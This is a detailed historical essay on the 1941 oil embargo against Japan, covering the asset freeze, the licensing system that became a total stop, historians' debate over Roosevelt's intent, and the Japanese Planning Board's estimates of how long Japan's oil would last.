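# The 1941 oil embargo on Japan and the risk that cutting off resources provokes an attack

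## Japan's dependence on foreign oil before July 1941

In the summer of 1941 the United States, Britain and the Netherlands stopped supplying oil to Japan, which produced almost none of its own. Japan had been at war in China for four years, and its troops were moving into southern French Indochina. That December it went to war with all three suppliers. It attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, British Malaya and the American-held Philippines within hours of each other, and by March 1942 it held the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. The United States had meant its economic measures as a warning. People still cite the case when they argue about whether such pressure restrains an adversary or provokes one.

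Much of that argument concerns why a state would attack first. An attack is preemptive if the state believes its enemy is about to strike, and preventive if no enemy attack is imminent but the state expects its relative strength to fall. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy defines preventive war by its aim of forestalling an adverse shift in power between two states. In an earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, he argues that the strength of the motive depends on leaders' expectations, including how fast their state will decline, how far behind it will end up and how likely a later war is.

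The attack on Pearl Harbor has been called both preemptive and preventive. A Hoover Institution essay and the Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025) call it a preemptive strike. In strict usage it was preventive, because Japan's leaders did not think the American fleet was about to attack them. They wanted to neutralise American power in the Pacific while the odds still favoured Japan. For this reason, an article on the History News Network calls the attack a classic preventive strike and keeps "preemption" for cases like Israel's first strike in 1967. In the summary printed ahead of Levy's article, Dale Copeland describes a "desperate preventive war" by leaders who expected to lose the resources they needed and saw war as the lesser evil.

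### The war in China and the turn south

The oil problem grew out of the army's ambitions on the Asian mainland. According to Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history, the army came to dominate Japanese politics in 1936, and the government adopted its programme. The programme included a "firm position" on the continent, which in practice meant conquering China, and expansion into southeast Asia for bases and raw materials. Fighting in China began in July 1937 and soon became a full-scale war that the army had neither expected nor wanted, and that Japan could not win. Between 1936 and 1941 the army grew from 20 divisions to 50, and the war kept consuming money, materials and fuel.

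Japan could not easily leave China either. The American government held that the only solution was a complete withdrawal of Japanese forces, and Morton judges that Japan's military leaders would never have agreed to this in return for American good will. Wolborsky (1994), in *Choke Hold*, a US Air University thesis on the wartime campaign against Japanese oil, adds that the army expected that any retreat or forced settlement would make it lose face at once and eventually lose its political power.

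Germany's victories in Europe in 1940 seemed to offer Japan a way to end its dependence on foreign oil. France and the Netherlands had fallen, Britain was fighting for survival, and their Asian colonies held the oil, rubber, tin and bauxite that Japan lacked. Japanese planners called these lands, together with the Philippines and their surroundings, the southern area. In September 1940 Japan occupied northern Indochina and signed the Tripartite Pact with Germany and Italy, under which each member promised to help another if a country not yet in the war attacked it. The signatories chiefly had the United States in mind, and Japan hoped the pact would keep it from interfering. In Morton's view, the pact had the opposite effect and added another obstacle to any understanding with Washington. In April 1941 Japan signed a neutrality pact with the Soviet Union, which made an advance southward look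 safer.

### How much oil, and from whom

Japan's own wells peaked in 1937 at 2.5 million barrels. Wolborsky puts that at less than 10 per cent of peacetime consumption, so the country must have used more than 25 million barrels a year and imported over nine-tenths of it. He says 80 per cent of imports came from the United States, which would be about 72 per cent of all the oil Japan consumed. *Japan's Oil Supply Is Vulnerable Item*, an American newspaper article from the war years, gives a similar breakdown of total supply: two-thirds from the United States, a fourth from the Dutch East Indies, and a tenth from Japan's own fields and others nearby in Manchuria and Sakhalin.

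Other published figures measure different things or are imprecise. Financial History (2020) applies the 80 per cent to Japan's oil requirements around 1937, which would be larger than its imports. A Macmillan textbook says the United States supplied over 90 per cent of Japan's oil needs in 1941. That is hard to reconcile with the sales from the Indies, and the figure may actually be the share that Japan imported from all countries. The Takshashila Institution figures, half from the United States and a quarter from the Indies, cover only crude oil during the 1930s, not gasoline or other refined products.

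The nine-tenths figure is probably the most important one for someone weighing a cutoff. If only the Americans had refused to sell, Japan could still have bought oil from the Indies and some smaller sources, but the joint refusal by the Americans, British and Dutch left it with very little oil to import.

A loss of foreign oil would affect the armed forces first, because there was little civilian use left to cut. The government had rationed civilian gasoline since 1938, and by 1941 few Japanese industries ran on oil. The navy was the largest consumer. Its modern ships burned oil where older ones had burned coal, and its doctrine of striking an enemy fleet with aircraft carriers across the Pacific required a great deal of it.

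### Attempts to escape the dependence

Japanese officials understood the danger of depending on foreign oil well before 1941. The government began taking control of oil purchasing and refining in 1934. By 1941 the country had 21 refineries, with a combined capacity close to its normal annual consumption, but the crude oil they processed came from abroad.

Japan responded to its dependence by buying as much oil as possible while American companies could still sell it. In July 1940 Roosevelt's administration restricted exports of aviation gasoline, but only of the very high grade that American forces used. Japanese buyers took slightly lower grades, most of which were good enough for aircraft or could easily be made so. According to *Memorandum by the Assistant Chief of the Division of Controls (Yost)*, an internal State Department paper from the spring of 1941, the department had licensed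 about 9.2 million barrels of gasoline for Japan since the restriction, more than twice what Japan normally imported in a year from all countries before the war. It had also licensed about 22 million barrels of crude, more than Japan had obtained from the United States in any year of the war in China. The partial restriction, and the prospect of more to come, may well have encouraged this hoarding. But more than half of the gasoline and about three-quarters of the crude had not yet left American ports, and Washington could still revoke the licences. By Wolborsky's figure, Japan held a reserve of 43 million barrels by the summer.

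Japan also tried to make oil at home from coal. A Seven-Year Plan of 1937 provided for 87 plants using three processes. By 1943 they were to produce 6.4 million barrels of gasoline and 7.7 million of heavy oil a year, about 14 million in all, which would have covered perhaps half of peacetime consumption. Because of technical problems, only a few plants ever produced fuel, and output peaked in 1942 at 1.5 million barrels, about a tenth of the target. In the autumn of 1941 the head of the Planning Board, the cabinet agency that estimated supplies of materials, judged synthetic fuel inadequate for any war in the near future.

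The remaining source was the Dutch East Indies, where Japan sent a special envoy, Kobayashi, to negotiate in September 1940. Yoshizawa replaced him in January 1941. Japan asked for an assured supply of oil, a part in developing the colony's resources, freedom for Japanese to enter and run businesses, access to closed ports, and a share of coastal shipping and fishing. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a postwar Japanese account written partly from the navy's standpoint, acknowledges several reasons for the Dutch refusal. The Dutch had distrusted Japan's expansion since its seizure of Manchuria in 1931. Japan had sided with Germany, which was occupying the Netherlands, and the Dutch government in London depended on Britain and did not want its goods to reach the Germans. Japan also stiffened Dutch resistance in January 1941 by sending warships along the Indochinese coast while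 it mediated a border war between Thailand and the French.

The talks failed on 18 June 1941 (the historian David Van Reybrouck, quoted by the Takshashila Institution, gives 17 June), but their failure did not itself stop the oil. Yost expected Japan to receive about 4 million barrels of gasoline from the Indies in 1941 under existing contracts. Time's *JAPAN* had repeated an unconfirmed newspaper story that oil companies there had virtually agreed to supply 40 per cent of Japan's needs for six months. Japan had oil for the time being, but its suppliers could change the terms. It had failed to get a guarantee or the economic foothold that would have made the supply hard to withdraw.

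### Who decided

No single person in Tokyo could decide how to deal with Japan's dependence on foreign oil. The cabinet of the prime minister, Prince Konoye Fumimaro, included an army minister and a navy minister, but the two general staffs drew up their own war plans and submitted them to the Emperor for approval before passing them to the ministers. The army saw Russia as the main enemy, while the navy saw the United States as the main enemy. According to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, another postwar Japanese study, disagreement over priorities blocked every attempt to substantially revise national defence policy.

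Ministers and military chiefs worked out a common policy in a Liaison Conference. The result tended to be a compromise that each service could read in its own way. An Imperial Conference then ratified it at a formal session before Emperor Hirohito, with some largely ritual questions. Hirohito rarely took an active part, but once he had sanctioned a policy, it bound everyone and, as Wolborsky notes, was very difficult to reverse. Even removing one minister was awkward. In July 1941 Konoye had the entire cabinet resign and formed a new one to get rid of his foreign minister, Matsuoka Yosuke, whose hostility to the United States endangered the talks in Washington. The navy minister, Oikawa, would stay on only if the new cabinet kept strictly to the policy already sanctioned.

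President Franklin Roosevelt made the final decisions in Washington and could overrule his advisers. Cordell Hull, the Secretary of State, conducted the negotiations with Japan, and Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, advised on the risk of war. The daily flow of oil depended on lower-ranking officials. The State Department issued export licences, and General Russell Maxwell administered export control and defined which grades of oil needed a licence. Yost wanted to cut Japan back to its usual pre-war quantities, starting with an unannounced change to the definition of aviation gasoline. The department's Far Eastern specialists preferred to delay most of the steps until Matsuoka had returned from a trip to Europe and Japan's oil contract in the Indies had been renewed.

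### The decision of 2 July 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June, four days after the Dutch talks collapsed, and Japan's leaders spent more than a week arguing over what to do. Matsuoka wanted to join the attack, the army favoured expanding southward, and Konoye preferred to wait and seek better relations with the United States. Roosevelt followed the argument through decoded Japanese messages and described it in a letter as "a real drag-down and knock-out fight".

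On 25 June 1941 Japan's cabinet approved a plan to establish bases in Indochina and Thailand, by force if necessary, and put it to a Liaison Conference the same day. The Liaison Conference considered a broader policy statement on 28 June, and an Imperial Conference adopted it on 2 July. Under this policy, Japan would continue the war in China and diplomacy over the southern area while preparing for war with Britain and the United States. It would attack the Soviet Union only if the German campaign there went well enough. The immediate step was to occupy southern Indochina.

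The text states that Japan would not hesitate to declare war on Britain and the United States. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War* interprets this as strong wording rather than a decision for war, because a later clause called for every diplomatic effort to keep the Americans out. Japanese writers prepared that account after the defeat and had an interest in interpreting the statement this way. Their interpretation fits the state of the planning, however, because in March 1941 the navy staff had completed only a very rough study of a total war against Britain and the United States. Morton, who had no such interest, also sees the text as a compromise, in which Japan would try to avoid committing itself while advancing south.

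Southern Indochina had airfields near Saigon and a harbour at Camranh Bay, within reach of Singapore, the Philippines and the Indies. Japan also wanted secure deliveries of rice and rubber from the colony. But its main purpose, according to the Japanese accounts, was to frighten the Dutch into an agreement on oil. It is less clear how far Tokyo foresaw the American response, because the two postwar studies do not quite agree. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy* describes the general embargo as a complete surprise to the government and the high command. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War* attributes the clause on war preparations partly to strong indications that the United States might take "resolute measures" over southern Indochina. Perhaps Japan's leaders expected some penalty but not the loss of all their oil.

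On 21 July the French government at Vichy gave in to what was in effect an ultimatum. Japanese forces moved in during the last week of the month, and on 26 July Roosevelt ordered Japanese assets frozen.

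## How the United States, Britain and the Netherlands cut off the oil

The freeze of July 1941 followed three years of smaller American measures, almost none of which affected the ordinary oil trade. The first had no legal force. According to the reference service EBSCO, the government announced a "moral embargo" in July 1938 on aircraft and parts for countries that bombed civilians, and in December 1939 it added metals used in aircraft, such as aluminium and molybdenum. That same month, the State Department stopped American firms from giving Japan plans, plants or technical information for making high-quality aviation gasoline, and Washington called American oil engineers home, according to the political scientist Lehmann's *Keeping Friends Close and Enemies Closer* (2009).

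A 1911 commercial treaty barred the United States from singling out Japan's trade, so in July 1939 Washington gave the required six months' notice to end it. The State Department's account, reproduced by ibiblio, presents this as clearing the way for retaliation. Officials then preferred to threaten an embargo rather than impose one. A May 1940 press dispatch in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past described the policy as using the threat to hold Japan in check until its war effort broke down or other countries were ready to help. According to the dispatch, even the boldest officials hoped never to carry out the threat.

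### Licences, scrap metal and the winter controls

In July 1940 Congress gave Roosevelt the power to halt or limit exports of materials needed for national defence. The Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, wanted to use it on all oil and scrap metal. Sumner Welles, the Under Secretary of State, had the order narrowed to aviation gasoline, lubricating oil and the best grade of scrap. Exporters could still ship these if officials granted them a licence. A United Press report in The Daily Times, *U.S. To Embargo War Materials As Defense Measure* (1940), described the order as making an embargo possible. A Japanese spokesman quoted in Papers Past's *U.S.A. AND THE EAST* said Welles had assured Japan's ambassador that licensing was not an embargo.

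The ban on scrap iron and steel came that autumn, after Japanese troops had entered northern Indochina. The Pittsburgh Press (1940) reported that the Navy then argued heatedly with Hull and Welles over whether to ban oil as well, while Roosevelt mostly listened. Hull and Welles said that Japan would certainly attack the Dutch East Indies if it lost American oil, and that the United States could not spare ships for those waters.

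Over the winter he extended licensing to one material after another. The State Department's *Economic measures by the United States affecting trade with Japan* lists at least nineteen proclamations and executive orders between 10 December 1940 and 28 May 1941. They covered iron and steel products, copper, zinc, nickel and much else, but exports of ordinary oil continued. By Lehmann's figures, shipments of crude and fuel oil had fallen from 21.2 million barrels in 1938 to 11.5 million in 1940, although Japanese buyers were collecting licences for far more.

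In December 1940 Stanley Hornbeck, the State Department's adviser on political relations, proposed letting Japan build expensive aviation-gasoline refineries and then withholding the catalysts they needed. The plan would have used up Japanese dollars while looking like cooperation, but Roosevelt did not adopt it.

In the spring of 1941 Yost drew up a more modest plan to cut Japan back to pre-war quantities, which anticipated much of what happened in August. It would have redefined aviation gasoline to cover anything above about 65 octane, required holders of outstanding licences to hand them in and apply again, and set the quota at the 1935–39 average. He argued, in part, that the existing controls misled the American public into believing that no aviation gasoline was reaching Japan. He also thought it practically certain that Japan was sending substantial amounts of American lubricating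 oil on to Germany across Siberia.

### The warnings

Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, had warned Roosevelt in person while on leave in 1939. He expected that if the United States cut off Japan's oil and Japan could not buy enough elsewhere, it would send its fleet to take the Dutch East Indies. He added that once the United States began sanctions it would have to see them through, possibly as far as war. In September 1940 he came to favour firmer measures, though he still thought them risky. His best-known warning came at the beginning of November 1941, too late to affect the decision on oil, when he cabled that Japan might act with "dangerous and dramatic suddenness", according to a chronology on ibiblio.

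In the week of the freeze, Admiral Stark sent Roosevelt a study by his chief of war plans, Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner, and endorsed it in general terms. Turner expected an embargo to bring a fairly early Japanese attack on Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, and possibly an early war with the United States. He recommended against an embargo at that time.

The State Department had accepted much the same reasoning for two years. Ruth Bacon, an official there, set out the reasons after the freeze in *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs*. She wrote that the American public did not want to risk war, and that other oil-producing countries would not join an embargo unless Washington promised them military help. The army and navy advised that they could not fight in both oceans at once. The department feared that an embargo would lead Japan to attack British or Dutch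 territory, which might start a wider war, but it did not expect Japan to respond by attacking the United States directly. An American memorandum of 25 July 1941, also on ibiblio, describes the earlier controls as too mild to have driven Japan towards Malaya or the Indies.

Roosevelt's advisers broadly agreed that an oil embargo could start a war, and they were right about where Japan would go for oil. But by July they thought Japan was less likely to attack soon. Bacon wrote that the German attack on the Soviet Union had made Japan less likely, for the time being, to respond to an embargo by promptly seizing the Indies, because a Japan at war in the Pacific could now be attacked from all sides. The rearmament of the Philippines and Singapore was also further along. These changes probably best explain why officials who had heeded the warnings for two years were willing to take the risk that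 summer.

### The freeze of 26 July

When Japan moved into southern Indochina, Roosevelt could protest but leave the trade alone, as the navy's advice implied. He could also cut oil exports to pre-war amounts, as Yost had proposed, or stop them completely. Harold Ickes, who coordinated US petroleum supplies, had urged a complete stop in June, but Roosevelt refused because he did not have enough navy for both oceans. The licensing rules of that month reflect the same caution. On 20 June the State Department issued a general licence that let certain petroleum products continue to leave from every coast except the Atlantic, and Japan's oil came from California.

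On the afternoon of 24 July, Roosevelt met Japan's ambassador, Nomura Kichisaburo, with Stark and Welles present. Welles (1941) recorded in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles)* that Roosevelt said the United States had let oil go to Japan for more than two years because cutting it off would have given Japan a reason or a pretext to move against the Dutch East Indies. Roosevelt then proposed to neutralise Indochina, with guaranteed Japanese access to its food and raw materials, but nothing came of the proposal.

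That same day Tokyo sent its embassy in Washington a message that American codebreakers intercepted (ibiblio, 1941). In it, Tokyo mentioned newspaper reports of a possible freeze or a general embargo on petroleum, and warned that a freeze would damage many parts of Japanese life. So at least the foreign ministry had considered the possibility before it happened.

Roosevelt announced the freeze on the evening of 25 July, and it took effect the next day. He imposed it by extending Executive Order 8389 to Japan. American banks now needed a Treasury licence to make transfers or allow withdrawals from any account in which Japan or its nationals had an interest. Even the Japanese embassy needed a licence to withdraw money for its running costs, as the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* shows. The order did not mention oil, and on paper it was only a warning,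 which is how the US Army's official history, on ibiblio, interprets it.

### The British and Dutch measures

Britain froze Japanese assets at the same time and gave notice that it was ending its trade treaties with Japan. It also closed some financial loopholes. Nelson Evening Mail's *NO OIL FOR JAPAN* (1941) reported that a British Treasury order had brought Hong Kong into the sterling area, which put the colony under British exchange control. Two days after the freeze, according to Welles's *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State* (1941), the British ambassador in Washington suggested that fuel suppliers on the east coast of South America delay serving Japanese ships returning home around Cape Horn. Welles promised to consider the suggestion immediately.

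The Dutch measure mattered most, since the Indies were the only other large source within Japan's reach. The colonial government required a special permit for every payment and shipment to or from Japan. According to a report in Papers Past, this suspended the agreement under which Japan received 1.8 million tons of petroleum products a year. That is about 13 million barrels, roughly half of Japan's peacetime consumption and far more than the Indies had usually sold it. The Dutch had refused Japan a long-term guarantee in June, and they could now stop even the existing contracts by not signing permits.

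Neither Britain nor the Netherlands had announced a permanent end to oil sales, and both had copied the American system, under which trade was legal with permission. In an editorial of 30 July 1941, *Economic Sanctions Against Japan*, the New Zealand newspaper The Press called the three governments' action an economic noose and thought its tightness would depend on what Japan did next.

### The petroleum order of 1 August

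The freeze left American officials with applications to answer and no instructions on how to answer them. On 31 July, in *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt*, Welles proposed refusing Japan metals, machinery, rubber, most chemicals and wood pulp. Japan could still buy petroleum products, but only up to the quantities normal in 1935–36 and up to a specified quality, set too low for use in aircraft. Meanwhile the Foreign Funds Control Committee, which handled the frozen money, would not act on any petroleum applications, and later it would grant licences only in line with the export control authorities' policy. Roosevelt returned the letter with the note "SW OK. FDR".

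The letter also covered what the United States bought from Japan, which probably mattered as much as the oil quota. Welles recommended that the United States allow no imports of Japanese silk and stop buying Japanese gold, the obvious ways for Japan to earn new dollars. Proceeds from any other Japanese imports could pay for whatever exports the government permitted, but he doubted that there would be any substantial applications. Under the approved policy, Japan could apply for a limited amount of oil but had very little prospect of earning the money for it. It would have to pay from the dollars it already held, most of which were now frozen.

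The next day the State Department cancelled every licence to export petroleum to destinations outside a short permitted list. *The Acting Secretary of State to Collectors of Customs* (Welles, 1941), the telegram sent to the ports, took effect at midnight and also withdrew the general licence of 20 June for Japan and other countries off the list. The cancellation covered millions of barrels of gasoline and crude that had not yet left American ports. The White House gave national defence as the reason, and Roosevelt also cited a shortage on the East Coast, although nobody could have shipped the Californian oil there.

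### How a quota became a total stop

A Japanese company that wanted a tankerload of crude from Los Angeles now needed two licences. The State Department had to issue an export licence, which depended on the grade of the oil and how much of the quota remained. The Treasury then had to issue a licence under the freezing order so that a bank could pay the American seller from a blocked account. If either office failed to act, the tanker could not load.

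Three officials, from the State, Treasury and Justice departments, set policy for the second licence. Dean Acheson, an Assistant Secretary of State, was the leading figure. He wanted a freeze with no gaps. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* reports that he claimed this would not provoke war.

On 7 August the Treasury Department (1941) said that funds control would deny petroleum applications unless the State Department had already issued an export licence. The Treasury was also preparing a memorandum on whether Japan should be allowed to pay from blocked accounts while it still had unblocked money elsewhere in the hemisphere. It would not act on pending applications to buy Latin American goods with blocked dollars until the policy was settled.

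Four days later the first obstacle disappeared. A footnote to Welles's telegram records that on 11 August the Secretary of State told the customs collector in Los Angeles that the department had issued new licences for certain petroleum products to Japan. He authorised their export, subject to the Treasury's licences. Japan still could not pay for the oil, because the committee did not release the dollars.

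The US government could stop the oil without announcing an embargo, by delaying applications. An application might wait for a memorandum on unblocked funds, and then for a ruling on which funds counted. A flat refusal would have been a visible decision that the Japanese embassy could protest to Hull or the President. Delay was just as effective and much harder to challenge.

### Japan's attempts to pay

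Japanese officials spent August and September looking for a form of payment that Washington would accept. The Department of Defense's *The "Magic" Background of Pearl Harbor*, a collection based on decoded Japanese messages, describes the search in a passage reposted by Sheehan (2009). One idea involved South America, where Japan had deposits. One official thought Japan might be able to send money there from the United States if relations improved, but could lose the use of its South American deposits if they got worse. He concluded that Japan would do well to heed American demands so that it could arrange to pay for petroleum. A finance officer promised to raise the matter with the State and Treasury departments and the funds control board.

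In late August Iguchi, a diplomat at the Japanese embassy, tried to avoid the question of payment. Japan was holding about 13,000 tons of goods that American customers had already paid for, including sugar, chrome ore and copra. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Assistant Secretary of State (Acheson)* records that Iguchi offered to send these goods on a Japanese ship. In return he asked for goods in the United States that Japanese buyers had paid for and that the export rules allowed to leave, which he believed included some petroleum. Acheson replied that he had no authority to accept even in principle and would put the facts to Hull once he had them all. He then complained that Japan was slow to let American residents withdraw their own money.

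The largest offer was a barter. According to Vandenbroeck, a history website and a weak source for a detail this specific, the Japanese government proposed through the trading company Mitsui to exchange 60 million dollars' worth of silk for American goods of equal value, mainly oil. The exchange would not require any bank to release dollars. The Japanese chose Raoul Desvernine, a lawyer known for hating Roosevelt, as their spokesman, which probably hurt the proposal. Acheson and the Vice President, Henry Wallace, rejected it on 15 September.

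Silk was a poor offer in any case. In the policy that Roosevelt approved on 31 July, Welles had already ruled out silk imports on the ground that the military needed no more, although civilian industry did. United Press Association's *EMBARGO ON OIL* reported that 175,000 American silk workers would lose their jobs when the government took over the remaining stocks. The government was apparently prepared to accept those job losses to keep Japan from earning anything.

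### Did Washington intend a full embargo?

Edward Miller argues in his 2007 book *Bankrupting the Enemy* that Roosevelt wanted to pressure Japan without ruining it, and that officials under him turned the freeze into a financial siege. The Globalist gives a similar account, in which Roosevelt meant to keep issuing licences and Acheson's committee took over while its superiors were away. Lehmann counts the historians Jonathan Utley and Irvine Anderson among those who blame hawks in the administration. Waldo Heinrichs thinks the embargo served to turn Japan southward and away from the Soviet Union. Scott Sagan argues that Roosevelt feared public opinion and would not retreat once the embargo was in place, however it had started.

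Lehmann himself argues that Roosevelt imposed the embargo deliberately and meant it to be obscure. Roosevelt acted only after it was clear that Japan would advance south. He put the trade under a complicated procedure run by supporters of economic warfare, and Welles told them at the start not to act on Japanese applications for "a week or so". An unannounced embargo would run down Japan's oil reserves while American forces in the Pacific grew, and it avoided an announcement that might have brought war at once. Lehmann's best evidence is a telegram that Churchill sent on 11 August, after meeting Roosevelt off Newfoundland. Churchill reported that the President planned to gain perhaps thirty days by negotiating, and to keep the economic measures "in full force" meanwhile.

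The telegram shows that Roosevelt wanted to buy time and did not intend to relax the pressure. It is less clear that he meant a total stop, because a strict quota could also be kept in full force. The State Department reported the new oil licences to Los Angeles on the day Churchill sent the telegram. If nobody intended Japan to have any oil, it is hard to see why officials worked out quotas by grade and year in a confidential letter to the President. Lehmann could answer that the letter would be passed down as instructions, so it had to keep up the pretence. That is possible, but he has no document in which Roosevelt orders a complete stop. Bacon, writing inside the State Department after the freeze, also did not describe American oil shipments as entirely cut off.

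Lehmann makes the larger claim that the United States had cultivated Japan's dependence on American oil since the 1920s to gain this leverage. That would not settle the matter either, because a government can hold leverage for years without deciding to use all of it in a particular week.

The story of the runaway committee also has problems. It relies partly on the absence of Acheson's superiors, and according to The Globalist, Hull was on holiday in West Virginia while Roosevelt and Welles were at sea. But the contents of the Department of Defense's volume list meetings between Hull and Nomura on 6, 8, 13 and 16 August, so Hull can have been away for only a few days around the conference. According to an account reposted by Sheehan (2009), Nomura brought a proposal to the first meeting that included restoring normal trade, and Hull put his copy in his pocket to study later. Roosevelt met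 Nomura on 17 and 28 August and 3 September. Both men therefore had several weeks to ask why no oil was leaving, if they wanted some to reach Japan.

A two-stage account fits the evidence best. At the end of July Roosevelt approved a severe quota that he could tighten or loosen, and he probably expected some oil to flow. Acheson's committee then withheld the money to pay for it. This went further than the approved policy required, though that policy had already closed off most of Japan's ways of earning dollars. By mid-September, when Wallace joined in rejecting the barter, the stop could no longer plausibly be described as the work of one assistant secretary acting alone. His superiors had let it become American policy, perhaps because reversing it would have looked like a concession. On this reading, Miller is closer to the truth about July and Lehmann about September.

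### Signs that the stop was total

The published rules would have misled an observer in August 1941, who could reasonably have concluded that Washington was rationing Japan's trade and might still allow it some oil. United Press Association reported that Roosevelt's order of 1 August had stopped the export of petrol and oil to Japan, but that some products could still go in pre-war quantities. The Treasury Department also let goods move between the Philippines and Japan under a general licence, and it had not yet decided what to do about cotton.

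The Japanese embassy, at least, could learn more from the payments, because it knew what had happened to its own applications. The clearest evidence came after 11 August, when Japan had export licences for particular cargoes. If the committee had been running a quota, Japan should have been able to pay for and load some of them within a few weeks. The petroleum that Iguchi asked about was a still better test, because by his account Japan had already paid for it and the export rules allowed it to leave. If it stayed in port too, the shortage of released dollars could not be the real reason. The embassy could also see that its proposals to pay from different sources all met the same delay, and that the United States would accept neither silk nor gold.

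Someone without access to the applications could have judged from tanker sailings whether Japan was still getting oil. According to Lehmann, no oil left the United States or the Dutch East Indies for Japan after 5 August. By the end of the month, the halt was hard to explain as a delay while clerks learned the new forms, particularly since the Dutch, who had their own permits and officials, were not shipping any oil either. The Japanese army was no longer waiting for the quota. On 12 September, according to a commentary by the Japanese archive JACAR, the war minister told students to economise because of the oil embargo and limited fuel reserves.

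## How long Japan's oil would last

After the tankers stopped in August 1941, Japan was left with the oil in its storage tanks, a little from its own wells and a very small amount made from coal. That summer and autumn, the Planning Board gave the country's leaders three estimates of how long Japan's oil would last. In July it expected most fuels to last a few months at most. In September it expected liquid fuel to run out by the following summer. At the end of October it calculated that Japan could fight for three years without quite running out if it captured the oil fields of the southern area. The estimates conflict less than they seem to because they cover different stocks and rates of use.

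### The estimates of July and September

General Suzuki Teiichi, the head of the Cabinet Planning Board, submitted the first estimate on 29 July, three days after the freeze and three days before Washington cancelled the petroleum licences. His staff had compared Japan's stocks with what military operations would require and worked out how soon the country would need fresh supplies. The board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941) put the supply of first-class crude oil at about four months, second-class crude at six, ordinary gasoline at two and a half and heavy oil at one and a half. Light oil would last about ten days, and aviation gasoline one to five months.

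The list compared wartime needs with only the stocks under government and civilian control, leaving out whatever the Board had already issued to the army and navy. Because the navy had its own oil tanks, the list is a poor guide to when the fleet would have had to stop. It better shows how soon the Board, which allocated materials to the services and to civilians, would have had nothing left to allocate. The Board nevertheless concluded from it that if the Western powers and their colonies broke off trade, Japan would have to take these materials by force within the periods listed.

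Suzuki (1941) gave the second estimate in early September, in *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*. (The printed text is dated 5 September, but the conference met on the 6th.) He said that the reserve of liquid fuel would be gone by the following June or July, however strictly the government restricted civilian use. If Japan could secure the main points of the southern area in three or four months, he expected some oil from there after about six months and full use of it after two years. If war began in December, the first southern oil would therefore arrive in about June, when the reserve might already be running out.

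### The October calculation

On 30 October Suzuki presented a fuller calculation to a Liaison Conference, for a war beginning in early December. According to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, the calculation started with 8.4 million tons of oil stored in Japan. The Board expected new production of 0.85 million tons in the first year of war, 2.6 million in the second and 5.3 million in the third. It also estimated the stock left at the end of each year, so the implied use for each year is the opening stock plus the new oil, minus the closing stock.

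| Year of war | Opening stock | New oil | Implied use | Closing stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.40 | 0.85 | 6.70 | 2.55 |
| Second | 2.55 | 2.60 | 5.00 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.15 | 5.30 | 4.75 | 0.70 |

All figures are in millions of tons, as printed. Stocks would be lowest at the end of the second year, when the remaining 0.15 million tons would last about eleven days. Japan would run out by then if it used 1.5 per cent more oil than planned over the first two years, or received 5 per cent less new oil.

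The first year's use looks too high, at 1.7 million more than the second year's. Fuel for the opening offensives could explain some of the difference. But the planners may also have subtracted about 1.5 million at the start as a reserve that was not to be used. Use over the three years would then be 5.20, 5.00 and 4.75 million, a much smoother series. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since the monograph's summary of the calculation shows no such deduction.

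If the reserve existed, the forecast was less desperate than it looked, because the tanks would have held about 1.65 million at the lowest point, enough for four months of fighting. The Board also left out oil that the navy had already moved to advanced bases, so Japan had somewhat more oil than the table suggests even if the reserve did not exist.

The unit is also uncertain, because the English text of the monograph gives tons but the planners were probably counting kilolitres. A kilolitre of oil weighs roughly nine-tenths of a ton, so 8.4 million kilolitres would be about 7.6 million tons, or 53 million barrels. The Japan Times' *Papers that pushed for Pacific War revisited* (2013) puts the stock in July at more than 7 million tons, and Donovan's *Oil Logistics in the Pacific War* gives 50 million barrels for September. If the Board had meant tons, the stock would have been nearly 60 million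 barrels, well above both figures, even though almost no oil had arrived for months.

Even read as kilolitres, the Board's figure is slightly higher than Donovan's and well above the 43 million barrels that Wolborsky gives for the summer. The sources may not all have counted the same tanks. The choice of unit does not affect the table, because every entry uses the same one, but it changes any comparison with barrels by about a tenth. The figures below treat the Board's numbers as kilolitres.

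### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates for aviation fuel show most clearly that the Board counted different stocks in July and October. In July it estimated that aviation gasoline would last between one and five months. In October it estimated that the army and navy would have 1.11 million tons of aviation fuel on 1 December, enough for two to three years. The stock cannot have grown that much, because Japan had imported almost nothing in between. The October figure was for the forces' own stock, which the July figure had left out.

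The same difference probably explains Suzuki's warning in September. For all the oil in Japan to run out by the following summer, the country would have had to use about 10 million kilolitres a year, about twice what the Board assumed at the end of October for a year of war. He was more likely talking about the stock that the Board could still distribute, which would also explain why he mentioned restrictions on civilian demand. But he said "the reserve of liquid fuel", and a listener could easily have thought he meant the navy's oil too.

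The other difference is the rate of use. Japan's peacetime consumption was about 25 million barrels a year, or roughly 4 million kilolitres. At that rate, 8.4 million kilolitres would last 25 months. It would last 19 months at the first-year war rate of 5.2 million, or 15 months if the whole 6.7 million was consumption. These figures exclude any new oil, including output from Japan's own wells.

In September 1941, however, the navy alone was burning 2,900 barrels an hour, according to Donovan. That is about 25 million barrels a year, or about as much as the whole country had used in peacetime. Donovan concludes that Japan would have run out in less than two years if it had done nothing. At that rate, the navy alone would have used up his 50 million barrels in almost exactly two years.

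The Japan Times article appears to make a related mistake. It says that Japan used 10,000 tons of oil a day and would have run out by the end of December 1942, but at that rate 7 million tons would last 700 days, or until about June 1943. Donovan's figure for the navy converts to about 10,000 tons a day, so the newspaper may have given the navy's use rather than the country's. To run out by the end of 1942, Japan would have had to use about 13,000 tons a day, or a little over 5 million kilolitres a year, which is close to the Board's figure for the first year of war without the supposed reserve.

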